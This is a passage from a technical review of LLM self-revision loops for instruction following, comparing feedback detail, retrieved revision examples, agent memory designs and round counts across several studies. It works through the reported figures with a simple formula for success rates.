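Adding the suspect line to the test results raised the success rate by 4.6 and 4.7 points. Since the rest of the prompt stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence here that giving a location helps. Even imperfect guesses can help, as about a third of the predicted lines may be wrong.

Adding the location produced larger gains, of 6.9 and 10.2 points, when the loop generated ten revisions per round. All ten came from the same prompt when the loop had only the test results, but with the locations, each prompt named a different suspect line. This probably made the revisions more varied and increased the chance that one would work. Yao and colleagues ran this comparison only on GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model that can find the faulty line from the test results might gain less.

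These results apply only partly to prose. Code can report exactly where a banned word or an overlong paragraph is, without a trained predictor. A missing section has no location to report, although a message could indicate where it belongs.

### How much of the gain came from the verdict

We can compare the studies by dividing the gain from a pass-or-fail verdict by the gain from the most detailed feedback each study tested. The baseline is resampling for Zhang and colleagues, independent attempts for Yen and colleagues, a single attempt for Ye and Yin, and three attempts without a verifier for Wei and colleagues.

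| Study | Task | Model | Share of the gain from a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Prose with six constraints | Llama-3.1-8B | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prose with six constraints | Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Yen and colleagues | Specialised roles | Five models | None |
| Yen and colleagues | Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% to 49% |
| Yen and colleagues | Code | Three other models | 21% or less |
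| Ye and Yin | Temporal logic | Four Qwen models | 16% or less |
| Wei and colleagues | Graphs | GPT-4o-mini | 75%, including selection |

The retrieved examples increase DVR's total gain, so the figures for prose would be somewhat higher without them. Measured against CRITIC instead, the figures for prose are 13% for Llama and 35% for Mistral.

Apart from the graph result, the table fits the idea that a verdict helps only to the extent that the model can find the error itself. The highest share was for a strong model working on code, where it can trace through its own program. The verdict did not help when the checklist contained requirements that were hard to infer. The graph result would be an exception if the message alone produced it, because GPT-4o-mini is a fairly weak model and one of its published errors was writing 19 nodes when the instruction required 15.

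Most of the clean comparisons concern code or formal languages. For prose, the evidence comparing levels of feedback comes mainly from small models from 2024, and no study in the table gave a leading model only a pass-or-fail verdict on a task with several stated constraints. Such a model might do as well with only a verdict as Sonnet did on code. But there is little reason to withhold the detail when a program does the checking, because the program has already identified which constraint failed and what it counted, and including this adds only a few words to the prompt.

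Suggesting a change requires more care. "Remove all the commas" is safe because there is only one way to comply. If a text has too many sentences, the model can delete some or merge them, and the better choice depends on the other constraints. Feedback that gives the number of extra sentences but not a way to fix them avoids steering the model towards deleting a sentence that contains a required keyword.

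### Feedback that models did not use

Detailed feedback does not guarantee a good revision. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions that followed detailed feedback on code, AdvancedIF and the specialised roles. It judged that 44% satisfied every request in the feedback, another 34% satisfied at least one request fully or in part, and 22% satisfied none. A second model agreed with these categories for 80% of the revisions it checked, but no people labelled the revisions.

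On the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the failed attempt before them. In one case, the test called a function name that the program did not define. Qwen's explanation mentioned the mismatch, but its code kept the old name in all five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same feedback, renamed the function and passed on its second attempt.

Stronger models also sometimes failed to fix the error that the feedback identified. In one AdvancedIF task, the assistant has to give advice on side jobs and decline other topics. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each revision, GPT-5.2 kept its argument about painting and changed only the side job it recommended.

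Other revisions followed the feedback but broke something else. On the podcast task, GPT-5.2 went from four failed requirements to one over four attempts. The fifth attempt fixed the last failure, a harmful generalisation about a group of people, but proposed new wording for material that the instructions said to leave to someone else, a requirement that the previous two attempts had met. Yen and colleagues found this pattern more often on AdvancedIF and the specialised roles than on code, because success in the first two depends on many separate requirements.

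Besides the latest message, the record of earlier attempts can also matter. When Yen and colleagues replaced the full text of earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and by 6.1 points on the specialised roles. Success changed by less than two points on AdvancedIF and code. A developer who shortens the history to save compute should first test the effect on the intended task.

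## Retrieved examples of past revisions

A feedback message describes the fault, but the model still has to make an edit that fixes it, and few-shot examples can show what such an edit looks like. The right edit depends on the constraint. To get under a length limit, the model has to delete or merge sentences, while a missing keyword requires new text. Five examples of shortening therefore help little with a missing keyword, and a mixed set has room for only one or two examples of each kind of edit.

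DVR collects examples from its own successful revisions in a store called the refinement repository, so developers don't have to write them by hand. ComplexInstruct has 21 types of constraint, so a developer who wanted eight examples of each would otherwise have to write 168.

### What DVR stores and how it picks examples

When a revision passes the check for the constraint that DVR picked, DVR saves the instruction, the old response, the tool's feedback and the new response, and labels the entry with the constraint's type. When a later response fails a constraint of that type, DVR randomly retrieves up to eight of these entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing the entries closest in meaning to the current task might work better, but they did not test this.

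The examples make the prompt much longer. The published revision of the text about music is about 280 words long with its instruction and feedback, so eight examples of that size would add more than 2,000 words to each revision prompt.

The type labels are also coarse. "Fewer than five sentences" and "at least five sentences" belong to the same type, and so do upper and lower word limits. A model that needs to shorten a text may therefore receive examples of lengthening one, although the repository is meant to match the example to the edit. The tool already detects whether the text is too long or too short, so a developer could easily add that to the label.

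### How much the examples add

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models without the repository, without the detailed feedback, and without both. They replaced the repository with five fixed examples. Both parts contributed to the gain over a single response, but the paper shows the results only in a chart.

Comparing DVR with CRITIC gives a rough upper limit for the repository's contribution. CRITIC only names the failed constraint and uses five fixed examples, so it resembles DVR without the detailed feedback or the repository. The table shows the instruction satisfaction rate with six constraints.

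| | CRITIC | DVR, store empty at the start | DVR, store filled beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.1% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.5% | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.3% | 63.1% | 64.2% |

When the repository started empty, it and the detailed feedback together added between 1.8 and 6.0 points. The repository alone probably added less, since some of the gain must have come from the feedback.

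The ablation also changed the number of examples, because DVR retrieves up to eight from the repository but uses only five fixed ones without it. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose as the prompt included more examples and levelled off at about eight. Some of the loss from removing the repository may therefore come from having fewer examples rather than less suitable ones. Comparing eight matched examples with eight from other constraint types would separate the two effects.

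### Starting with an empty store

Zhang and colleagues filled the store beforehand by running DVR on 6,000 instructions that were not in the test set. Across four models and six levels of difficulty, this scored higher than starting with an empty store in 22 of 24 comparisons, but by an average of only 0.8 points. The difference was under two points in 20 of the comparisons, and the largest was 3.1 points, for Llama-3-8B with six constraints. Even on the comma ban, where DVR helped Mistral-7B most, compliance was 71.3% with an initially empty store and 72.9% with a filled one.

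A likely reason is that an empty store fills quickly. It has eight examples of every type after only 168 entries, and a test with thousands of instructions produces many more failures than that. The store collects examples more slowly for constraints that the model rarely violates, but those constraints also require fewer repairs.

The scores for an empty start are averages over the whole run, so results on the first few dozen instructions could be weaker. An application with little traffic would stay in that early phase longer and might gain more from starting with a filled store. For a busy application, processing 6,000 extra instructions is hard to justify when the gain is less than a point.

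### Stored revisions that broke another constraint

DVR checks only the chosen constraint before it saves a revision, so the store can contain bad examples, such as a music text that meets the sentence limit but has lost two of its three required placeholders. A later prompt could present that text as a successful revision, next to an instruction that requires three placeholders. A model that imitates it may learn to meet a length limit by cutting required content.

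Zhang and colleagues don't report how many stored revisions introduced a new violation. If a revision has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of five other constraints, about 23% of stored revisions would contain at least one new violation (1 − 0.95⁵).

The remedy is to save a revision only if it meets the chosen constraint and still meets every constraint that the old response met. This needs no extra checks, because DVR already runs all its tools on the new version at the start of the next pass and only has to wait for those results before saving. The same rule would suit a loop that accepts a revision only when it meets more constraints in total than the old response.

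Zhang and colleagues warn that faulty tools can also fill the store with bad examples. Their test with inaccurate counters suggests that the harm is limited, because compliance never fell below the rate without revision, even though DVR must have saved some revisions that passed only by luck.

### Retrieved corrections for reasoning problems

Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, tested a related design on reasoning rather than instruction compliance. A stronger teacher model, GPT-5-mini, builds their "contrastive reflection memory" from questions that a weaker model got wrong. For each question, it explains the mistake, writes a corrected answer, states a general principle and rewrites the wrong answer so that the error stands out. A filter then removes entries whose correction is wrong.

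The weaker model answers each new question, then judges its answer using three retrieved entries. If the answer seems wrong or the model is too uncertain about it, the model writes a new one from scratch. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, a difficult version of a school maths test.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64.0% |
| Fixed examples instead of retrieved ones | 54.6% |
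| Editing the old answer instead of starting again | 53.6% |
| Retrieved entries in the first prompt, with no check or second answer | 44.6% |

Retrieval added 9.4 points for GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, which supports the idea that examples should match the task. However, this was an unusually favourable case. The full method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on this test by about 23 points over ordinary few-shot prompting, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only three. Averaged over nine tests, the gains were 8.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.9 for Llama.

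The advantage of starting again may not carry over to writing under constraints. In maths, one wrong step can invalidate every step after it, so the old answer may be of little use. A text that meets five of six constraints is worth keeping, and a new draft could violate some of those five.

The size of the store mattered much more than it did for DVR. GPT-3.5's accuracy was around 53% to 54% with 100 to 400 entries, and 66.0% with 800. Solutions to maths problems can go wrong in many ways, so a larger store is more likely to contain a relevant mistake. Most of DVR's constraint types need only one or two kinds of edit, which a few examples can cover.

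Li and colleagues also removed parts of the memory one at a time, using the correct answers to decide which responses to redo. Accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8% without the teacher, 64.2% without the worked corrections of wrong answers, 66.4% without the filter, and 67.8% without the general principles. The worked corrections were evidently more useful than the principles drawn from them.

### How errors spread through an agent's memory

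Most evidence on how bad examples affect results over time comes from studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and often store past attempts for reuse. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for what to store, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, and found that when a new task resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce similar output. This helps if the stored attempt was correct, but otherwise the agent may repeat the error, store the result and pass the error on to later tasks.

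The three agents answered questions about health records, predicted a car's path and identified attacks on a network. All began with a small set of correct examples.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
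| Attempts that closely matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt did worse than keeping only the original examples, by four points on health records and eight on driving. Strict selection did best on all three tasks. Storing the attempts that a language model approved gave mixed results, and on driving it did worse than keeping only the original examples.

For revision loops, this suggests saving only revisions that code has checked. If a critic is the only verifier, as in DeCRIM, a few examples checked by hand may be safer than a store that grows automatically.

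Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting entries that had led to poor results when the agent reused them. When they judged results against correct answers, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because such judges sometimes remove useful examples. DVR never deletes entries, but it could record how often revisions succeed when a given entry is in the prompt.

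A bad entry does less harm when the model also sees good ones. *MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately distorted records in the memory of an agent that handles text and images. The distortion raised the failure rate by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported it. The records held facts, not revisions, but the result is a reason to retrieve several examples instead of one.

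Correct entries can cause failures too. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved reliably without memory but failed with it. A model judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of cases. In others, the agent misused a valid item or applied it in the wrong situation. Similarly, a model revising a text might copy an example of lengthening when it needed to shorten the text.

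### Storing records or the lessons drawn from them

DVR stores examples of responses before and after revision. A system could instead store a lesson, such as "merge short sentences to meet a sentence limit". A lesson takes up less space, but the model that writes it may generalise wrongly.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that stored records with agents that stored lessons on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text. Across three models, the average success rate was 53.5% with records and 49.0% with lessons. The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the guidance. Storing the guidance for reuse lowered success by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points in the four settings they tested.

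An agent can relearn a wrong lesson after it is deleted. If the agent acted on the lesson, the record of that action stays in memory, and the agent may later draw the same lesson from it. Wang and colleagues found that lessons with a suspect ancestor were usually more likely to be suspect, but this is only a correlation.

One experiment gave an agent correct, incorrect or no instructions for 30 tasks. The agent succeeded on 40% with correct instructions, 20% with incorrect ones and 23% with none. The benefit of correct instructions is fairly clear, but the apparent harm from incorrect ones amounts to a single task.

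The number of retrieved records also affected success on the household tasks. One model succeeded 86.0% of the time with one record, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. DVR's eight examples are therefore a sensible starting point for tuning, but eight won't be the best number in every case.

### When lessons become standing rules

Another problem with stored lessons is that they can accumulate. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined files of standing instructions for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md, in 1,867 public software projects. The number of instructions in such a file more than tripled over its lifetime.

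To find out why, Chakrabarti gave Claude Haiku 4.5 general tasks from IFEval but hid their constraints, which code still checked. After each round, a second model, the maintainer, received vague complaints, for example that the number of paragraphs was wrong, and edited a list of rules for Haiku to follow in the next round. Each round used a new maintainer that didn't know why earlier ones had written their rules.

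After 51 rounds, the lists were on average 211.3% longer than the original IFEval instructions. In another condition, maintainers could attach comments that only later maintainers would see. A comment recorded the failure behind a rule, its suspected cause and whether the rule had worked. With comments, the lists ended up only 1.4% longer than the originals. A maintainer that knows why a rule exists can better tell when to delete it without bringing back an old failure.

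The extra rules did not reduce compliance, as responses met 44.0% of the hidden constraints in both conditions. The lists were also short. IFEval items in a related experiment averaged 2.2 instructions, so growth of 211.3% would mean about seven rules instead of two. Stronger maintainers added more rules. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5's lists were 1.7 times their original length and Claude Opus 5's were 6.7 times. With Opus 5, comments also raised compliance by 8.3 points, although the margin of error was 7.7 points.

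Vague feedback was a bigger obstacle than list length. Haiku met 22.2% of the constraints with no rules and 85.6% with the original instructions, and the stored lessons closed only about a third of that gap.

Chakrabarti also used real user requests, with a model as judge, to test two existing ways of accumulating lessons. After six rounds, one of them, Dynamic Cheatsheet, produced lists about four times the reference length, and responses met 48.8% of constraints. With comments, the lists were only 14.5% over the reference length, and responses met 47.8% of constraints, so the shorter lists did not clearly raise or lower compliance.

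DVR's repository avoids much of this problem. A standing rule applies to every response, but DVR retrieves a past revision only after a response fails the same type of constraint, and it retrieves at most eight at a time. The repository can therefore grow without lengthening the prompt. Each entry also includes the feedback that prompted the revision, so reviewers can see why the model made the change.

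## How many rounds to run and why the gains level off

A round of revision helps if it fixes more responses than it breaks. This gets harder in later rounds because fewer failing responses remain to be fixed and more passing ones can be broken. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a formula for the success rate after any number of rounds.

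### A formula for the success rate

The formula needs two quantities. The repair rate p is the probability that a failing response passes after one round, and the retention rate c is the probability that a passing response still passes. A response can pass after a round either because it passed before and the revision kept it intact, or because it failed before and the revision fixed it. By the law of total probability, the new success rate is the sum of the two:

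Aₜ₊₁ = c·Aₜ + p·(1 − Aₜ)

Here Aₜ is the share of responses that pass after t rounds, and A₀ is the share of drafts that pass.

The success rate levels off when another round leaves it unchanged. Setting Aₜ₊₁ and Aₜ both equal to L and solving for L gives the limit:

L = p / (1 − c + p)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by c − p. After t rounds, the success rate is therefore

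Aₜ = L − (c − p)ᵗ (L − A₀)

Suppose half of the drafts pass, the retention rate is 0.95 and the repair rate is 0.2. The limit is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. At that point, out of every 100 responses, each round spoils 4 of the 80 that pass and repairs 4 of the 20 that fail, so the pass rate stays the same. If the retention rate is 1 instead, revision spoils no passing responses and the limit is 100%.

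| Rounds | Retention 0.95, repair 0.2 | Retention 1, repair 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 63.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 94.6% |
| Limit | 80% | 100% |

Spoiling one good response in twenty costs only 2.5 points in the first round but 20 points in the long run.

The limit is the same whatever the starting pass rate. With a retention rate of 0.95 and a repair rate of 0.2, a pass rate of 90% would drop to 87.5% after one round and keep falling towards 80%. A loop with those rates is only worth running on tasks where fewer than 80% of drafts pass.

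### How well the formula fits

Yang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-8B, and eight datasets, including IFEval, though not in every combination. They mainly used five rounds of intrinsic self-correction, in which the model saw the question and its latest answer and tried again. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the curves they predicted closely matched the measured ones. When they set Llama-3-8B's starting accuracy by hand to values between 0% and 100%, its accuracy always converged to the same level.

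The formula also accounts for cases where self-correction lowers accuracy. Asking Llama-3-8B "Are you sure?" about its answers to school maths problems made its accuracy fall over successive rounds and level off below where it began. The question made the model abandon correct answers, which lowered the retention rate and therefore the limit.

The limit on self-correction depends on the model and the task, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". They based that claim on the limits they measured, which were not very high. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 correct its own answers to logic problems in 2026, it fixed about 74% of the wrong ones and made none of the right ones wrong, which gives a limit of 100% under the formula.

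A further test simulated an oracle, a verifier that is always right, by ending the loop for each question once the model answered it correctly. This makes the retention rate 1. The formula again fitted well, and accuracy rose past the limit for intrinsic self-correction. The experiments did not cover verifiers that make mistakes or return detailed feedback, both of which are usual in a revision loop.

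The formula also covers a verifier that makes mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects 25% of good responses, and revision spoils 20% of those, the retention rate is 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95. If it also wrongly accepts a third of bad responses, and revision fixes 30% of the bad responses it rejects, the repair rate is 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. These rates match the first example, so the limit is again 80%.

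However, the formula assumes that every response can change in every round. DVR and DeCRIM stop working on a response once it passes all the checks, so a bad response that the verifier accepts stays bad. With the same error rates, and errors independent from round to round, a loop that stops at the first pass would end at 66%, not 80%.

### Why good verifiers don't lead to 100%

When code checks every constraint accurately, the retention rate should be close to 1 and the success rate should approach 100%. In practice, the success rate often levels off far lower. With six constraints, DVR raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate to only 49.6%.

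A likely reason is that repair rates differ between instructions. A model may remove an extra comma nearly every time but almost never fix a response that breaks an awkward combination of length limits. The easy failures are fixed first, so the average repair rate for the remaining ones falls each round. One version of Yang and colleagues' theory lets the rates vary by question, but their formula for a whole dataset treats the average rates as constant.

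Suppose again that half of the drafts pass and the retention rate is 1. For half of the failing drafts, the model has a 40% chance of repairing each one per round. It never repairs the other half. The average repair rate in the first round is 20%, as before.

| Rounds | Equal repair rates | Half the failures never repaired | Share of remaining failures repaired in that round, unequal case |
|---|---|---|---|
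| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 66.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 69.6% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 73.1% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 74.8% | 0.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The two cases are identical after one round, so it takes at least two rounds to tell them apart. A developer who extrapolated from a single round would expect 94.6% after ten rounds but get 74.8%.

This problem may be less visible in intrinsic self-correction, because the model sometimes changes correct answers to easy questions into wrong ones. It can then fix those answers in later rounds, which keeps the average repair rate up. An accurate verifier stops revision once an answer is correct, so these easy questions no longer raise the average in later rounds.

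### Meeseeks: three attempts at the same request

*Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meeseeks, a test that measures compliance after each of two revisions. It has more than 700 requests in Chinese, all with objective requirements, such as how many comments to write and how many words each should have. After the first and second responses, the model receives a list of the requirements it missed, with the reason for each failure, and answers the original request again. Its earlier responses and the feedback stay in the conversation.

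A language model writes a short program to extract the relevant part of the response, and code then checks requirements such as word counts. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judges the remaining requirements. When three annotators checked the results, the whole process was 98.4% accurate.

The paper's main measure is the instruction satisfaction rate, which it calls the utility rate. The last two columns below are calculated from this rate and show the share of still-failing responses that each revision made compliant.

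| | First response | After one revision | After two revisions | Failures repaired, first revision | Failures repaired, second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 58.3% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 36% | 18% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 57.8% | 72.3% | 76.9% | 34% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 48.2% | 61.3% | 69.7% | 25% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 33% | 21% |
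| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 34.6% | 49.2% | 56.1% | 22% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6% | 48.5% | 54.7% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 31.5% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 45.3% | 53.1% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.8% | 41.7% | 47.1% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 12% | 7% |

The second revision repaired a smaller share of failures than the first for all 11 models. If the repair rate had stayed constant, the final scores would have been 1.4 to 6.5 points higher. The rate would drop this way if some failures were harder to repair than others, but there are other possible causes. For example, a longer conversation might make the feedback harder to use, or a later revision might undo an earlier fix.

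The figures for o3-mini (high) would be consistent with the model never repairing 47% of its failures and having a 69% chance of repairing each of the others in each revision. Its score would then level off at about 80%, only two points above its result after two revisions. This only illustrates how close the ceiling could be, because two measurements aren't enough to test an explanation with two adjustable numbers.

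Scores by type of requirement support the idea that some failures are much harder to repair than others. After two revisions, GPT-4o met 94.4% of requirements on the number of items, but only 58.9% of those on word counts and 47.2% of those on language, such as keeping a 1:1 ratio of Chinese to English. Some of that difference may have been present in the first responses.

In Wang and colleagues' table, the largest gain between the first and third responses was 30.2 percentage points, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3-mini (high) gained 19.8. They write that most models improved by more than 50 percentage points, but they may have confused percentage points with percentages, since seven of the 11 models improved by more than 50% relative to their first score.

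### Ten rounds of feedback from a model that knew the answer

Meeseeks stops after two revisions. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran up to ten rounds with much better feedback. They tested reasoning and knowledge, including competition maths, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication. They left out instruction following because they did not trust a language model to grade it.

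The models tested were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Each model attempted a question, received feedback if its answer was wrong, and tried again with all its earlier answers and feedback in the prompt. The loop ended once the model answered correctly, so a later round could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

They compared three kinds of feedback:

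- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- an explanation by the same model, which could now see the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution
- an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the same information.

A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in an explanation. The explanations from GPT-4.1 mini worked best. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, they brought Llama-4-Maverick to 73.3% after ten rounds, 26.7 points more than the bare statement did. On GPQA, the science questions, they brought it to 96.5%, 10.6 points more than the bare statement.

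Accuracy typically rose quickly during the first two to four rounds and much more slowly after that. After ten rounds, every model was still below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the correct feedback. Even the best models were 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, no model exceeded 20% accuracy.

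To find out why, Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the questions that the two versions of Claude still got wrong. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

| | Model resisted correct feedback | Feedback was poor | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro, Claude 3.7 thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
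| TriviaQA, Claude 3.7 thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| GPQA, Claude 3.7 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPQA, Claude 3.7 thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024, both versions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Resistance to correct feedback was therefore the main cause in every case. The term may mislead, because it covers any failure to act on correct feedback, including when a model understands a correction but can't do the maths.

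Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why models resist feedback. Models that were more confident in their first answers were not more resistant, and neither familiar subjects nor long chains of reasoning made much difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the difficulty.

One symptom was that models often returned to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions after being told these were wrong. Raising the temperature a little in each round made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. It helped more to generate 25 answers, discard any the model had already given, and choose at random from the rest, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

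These results don't show how soon a writing loop will level off, because correcting a wrong maths answer may require an insight the model doesn't have, while a banned word only needs replacing. But the results from Meeseeks, which does concern constraints, show the same early slowdown.

### Rounds in DVR and DeCRIM

Zhang and colleagues tested DVR on Llama-3.1-8B with different limits on the number of attempts. Compliance rose as the limit increased and levelled off at five. DVR resets its counter after each successful repair, so a single response can go through more than five revisions.

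The gains must have levelled off because the model had almost no chance of repairing most of the remaining violations, or because DVR was not trying to repair them. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, about a third of the violations would survive five attempts (0.8⁵), and a sixth attempt would still repair a fifth of those. In fact, further attempts added very little. DVR probably did not try to repair some of the violations, because Llama-3.1-8B often left out a tool that the instruction needed.

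Ferraz and colleagues tested DeCRIM with Mistral 7B for up to ten rounds and report which round gave the best score. The first row is a version of Self-Refine, in which the model gives itself general feedback without checking constraints one by one.

| Constraint list | Critic | Best round, RealInstruct | Best round, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Mistral itself (Self-Refine) | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral's own | Mistral itself | 6 | 4 |
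| Mistral's own | fine-tuned Mistral | 10 | 10 |
| correct list | Mistral itself | 4 | 6 |
| correct list | fine-tuned Mistral | 10 | 10 |
| correct list | GPT-4 | not tested | 4 |
| correct list | oracle | 10 | 8 |

This is limited evidence for running all ten rounds with a reasonably good critic, because the best round can beat the others by a single instruction and the table doesn't show how much the later rounds added. Ferraz and colleagues also note that most revisions took place in the first round.

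A poor critic also wastes time. On RealInstruct, generating one response per instruction took 2.5 hours in total. DeCRIM took 5.6 hours with the fine-tuned critic and the correct list, and 11.2 hours when Mistral did every step itself, which did not improve compliance.

### Early stopping protects responses that already pass

The clearest evidence about when to stop revising comes from small models writing code. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A program tested the code and returned any error message, and a model then revised the code.

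In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as the code passed. In the other, the model had to revise every program in every round, including those that already worked. The table gives the number of problems solved, and each count comes from a single run.

| | Drafts that passed | Net change after one forced revision | One round, early stopping | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
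| Llama-3.2-3B | 76 | −7 | 90 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B drafts, Llama-3.2-3B revises | 69 | −6 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| The same pair, with a step that analyses the error | 78 | −10 | 96 | 100 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 132 | −7 | 136 | 136 | 136 |

With the same models and feedback, whether revision helped or did harm depended on whether the loop stopped in time. Forced revision broke 43% of the programs that Llama-3.2-3B had got right at first, and 14% of those that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had. Of the 12 forced rounds in McAndrews's table, 11 were net losses. McAndrews describes every forced round as a net loss, but the third round for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B left the total unchanged.

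The formula explains these losses. With early stopping, the first round repaired 14 of Llama-3.2-3B's 88 failures. If forced revision repaired the same 14, it must have broken 21 of the 76 working programs to produce a net loss of seven. That gives a repair rate of 16%, a retention rate of 72% and a limit of about 37%. Since 46% of the drafts already passed, forced revision could only lower the success rate. Early stopping avoids this because it keeps the retention rate at 1.

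Even with early stopping, the gains shrank quickly. Llama-3.2-3B repaired 16% of the remaining failures in the first round, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. Repair rates also differed by type of error. On HumanEval, the models fixed 50% to 67% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only 4% to 24% of errors where the program ran and gave the wrong result. The error message identifies the undefined name, while a wrong result doesn't reveal the faulty logic.

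McAndrews also ran the whole loop five times, with early stopping and up to three rounds. Llama-3.2-3B solved an average of 94.0 problems, compared with 76.6 without revision, so the benefit doesn't depend on one lucky run. Larger models probably break fewer working programs, since the difference between the two 3-billion-weight models suggests that ability matters as well as size.

### Resampling with five tries

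Some of a loop's gain may come simply from having more chances, so resampling provides the fairest comparison. If every instruction had the same probability q of success with a single response, the chance that at least one of five independent responses would pass is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

Zhang and colleagues measured how well resampling with five tries works on ComplexInstruct. The table compares their results with this prediction for instructions with six constraints.

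| | Single response | Five tries, predicted | Five tries, measured | DVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.4% | 68.0% | 31.0% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 76.7% | 36.3% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.9% | 89.2% | 50.7% | 64.2% |

Resampling did far worse than predicted because the models tended to fail the same instructions every time. Its gains therefore level off for the same reason as those from revision. Errors in choosing the tools may also have contributed to the shortfall, if they led the loop to accept responses without checking every constraint.

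DVR raised the rate by another 13 to 17 points and took about as long as resampling in the timing test with Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues also timed branch-solve-merge, in which the model writes a separate response for each constraint and then merges them.

| Method (Mistral-7B) | Seconds per instruction | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 5.9 | 6.3% |
| Reflexion | 20.5 | 5.8% |
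| Resampling | 32.3 | 6.8% |
| DVR | 33.9 | 23.4% |
| ReAct | 36.5 | 10.7% |
| CRITIC | 38.0 | 18.1% |
| Several responses, model picks | 41.3 | 5.8% |
| Branch-solve-merge | 46.2 | 5.2% |

All of these methods took at least three times as long as a single response, and only three of them clearly improved compliance. DVR increases the wait for an answer from six seconds to 34. A system with enough processors can shorten the wait for resampling by generating all five responses at once. Revisions have to run one after another because each depends on the result of the last check.

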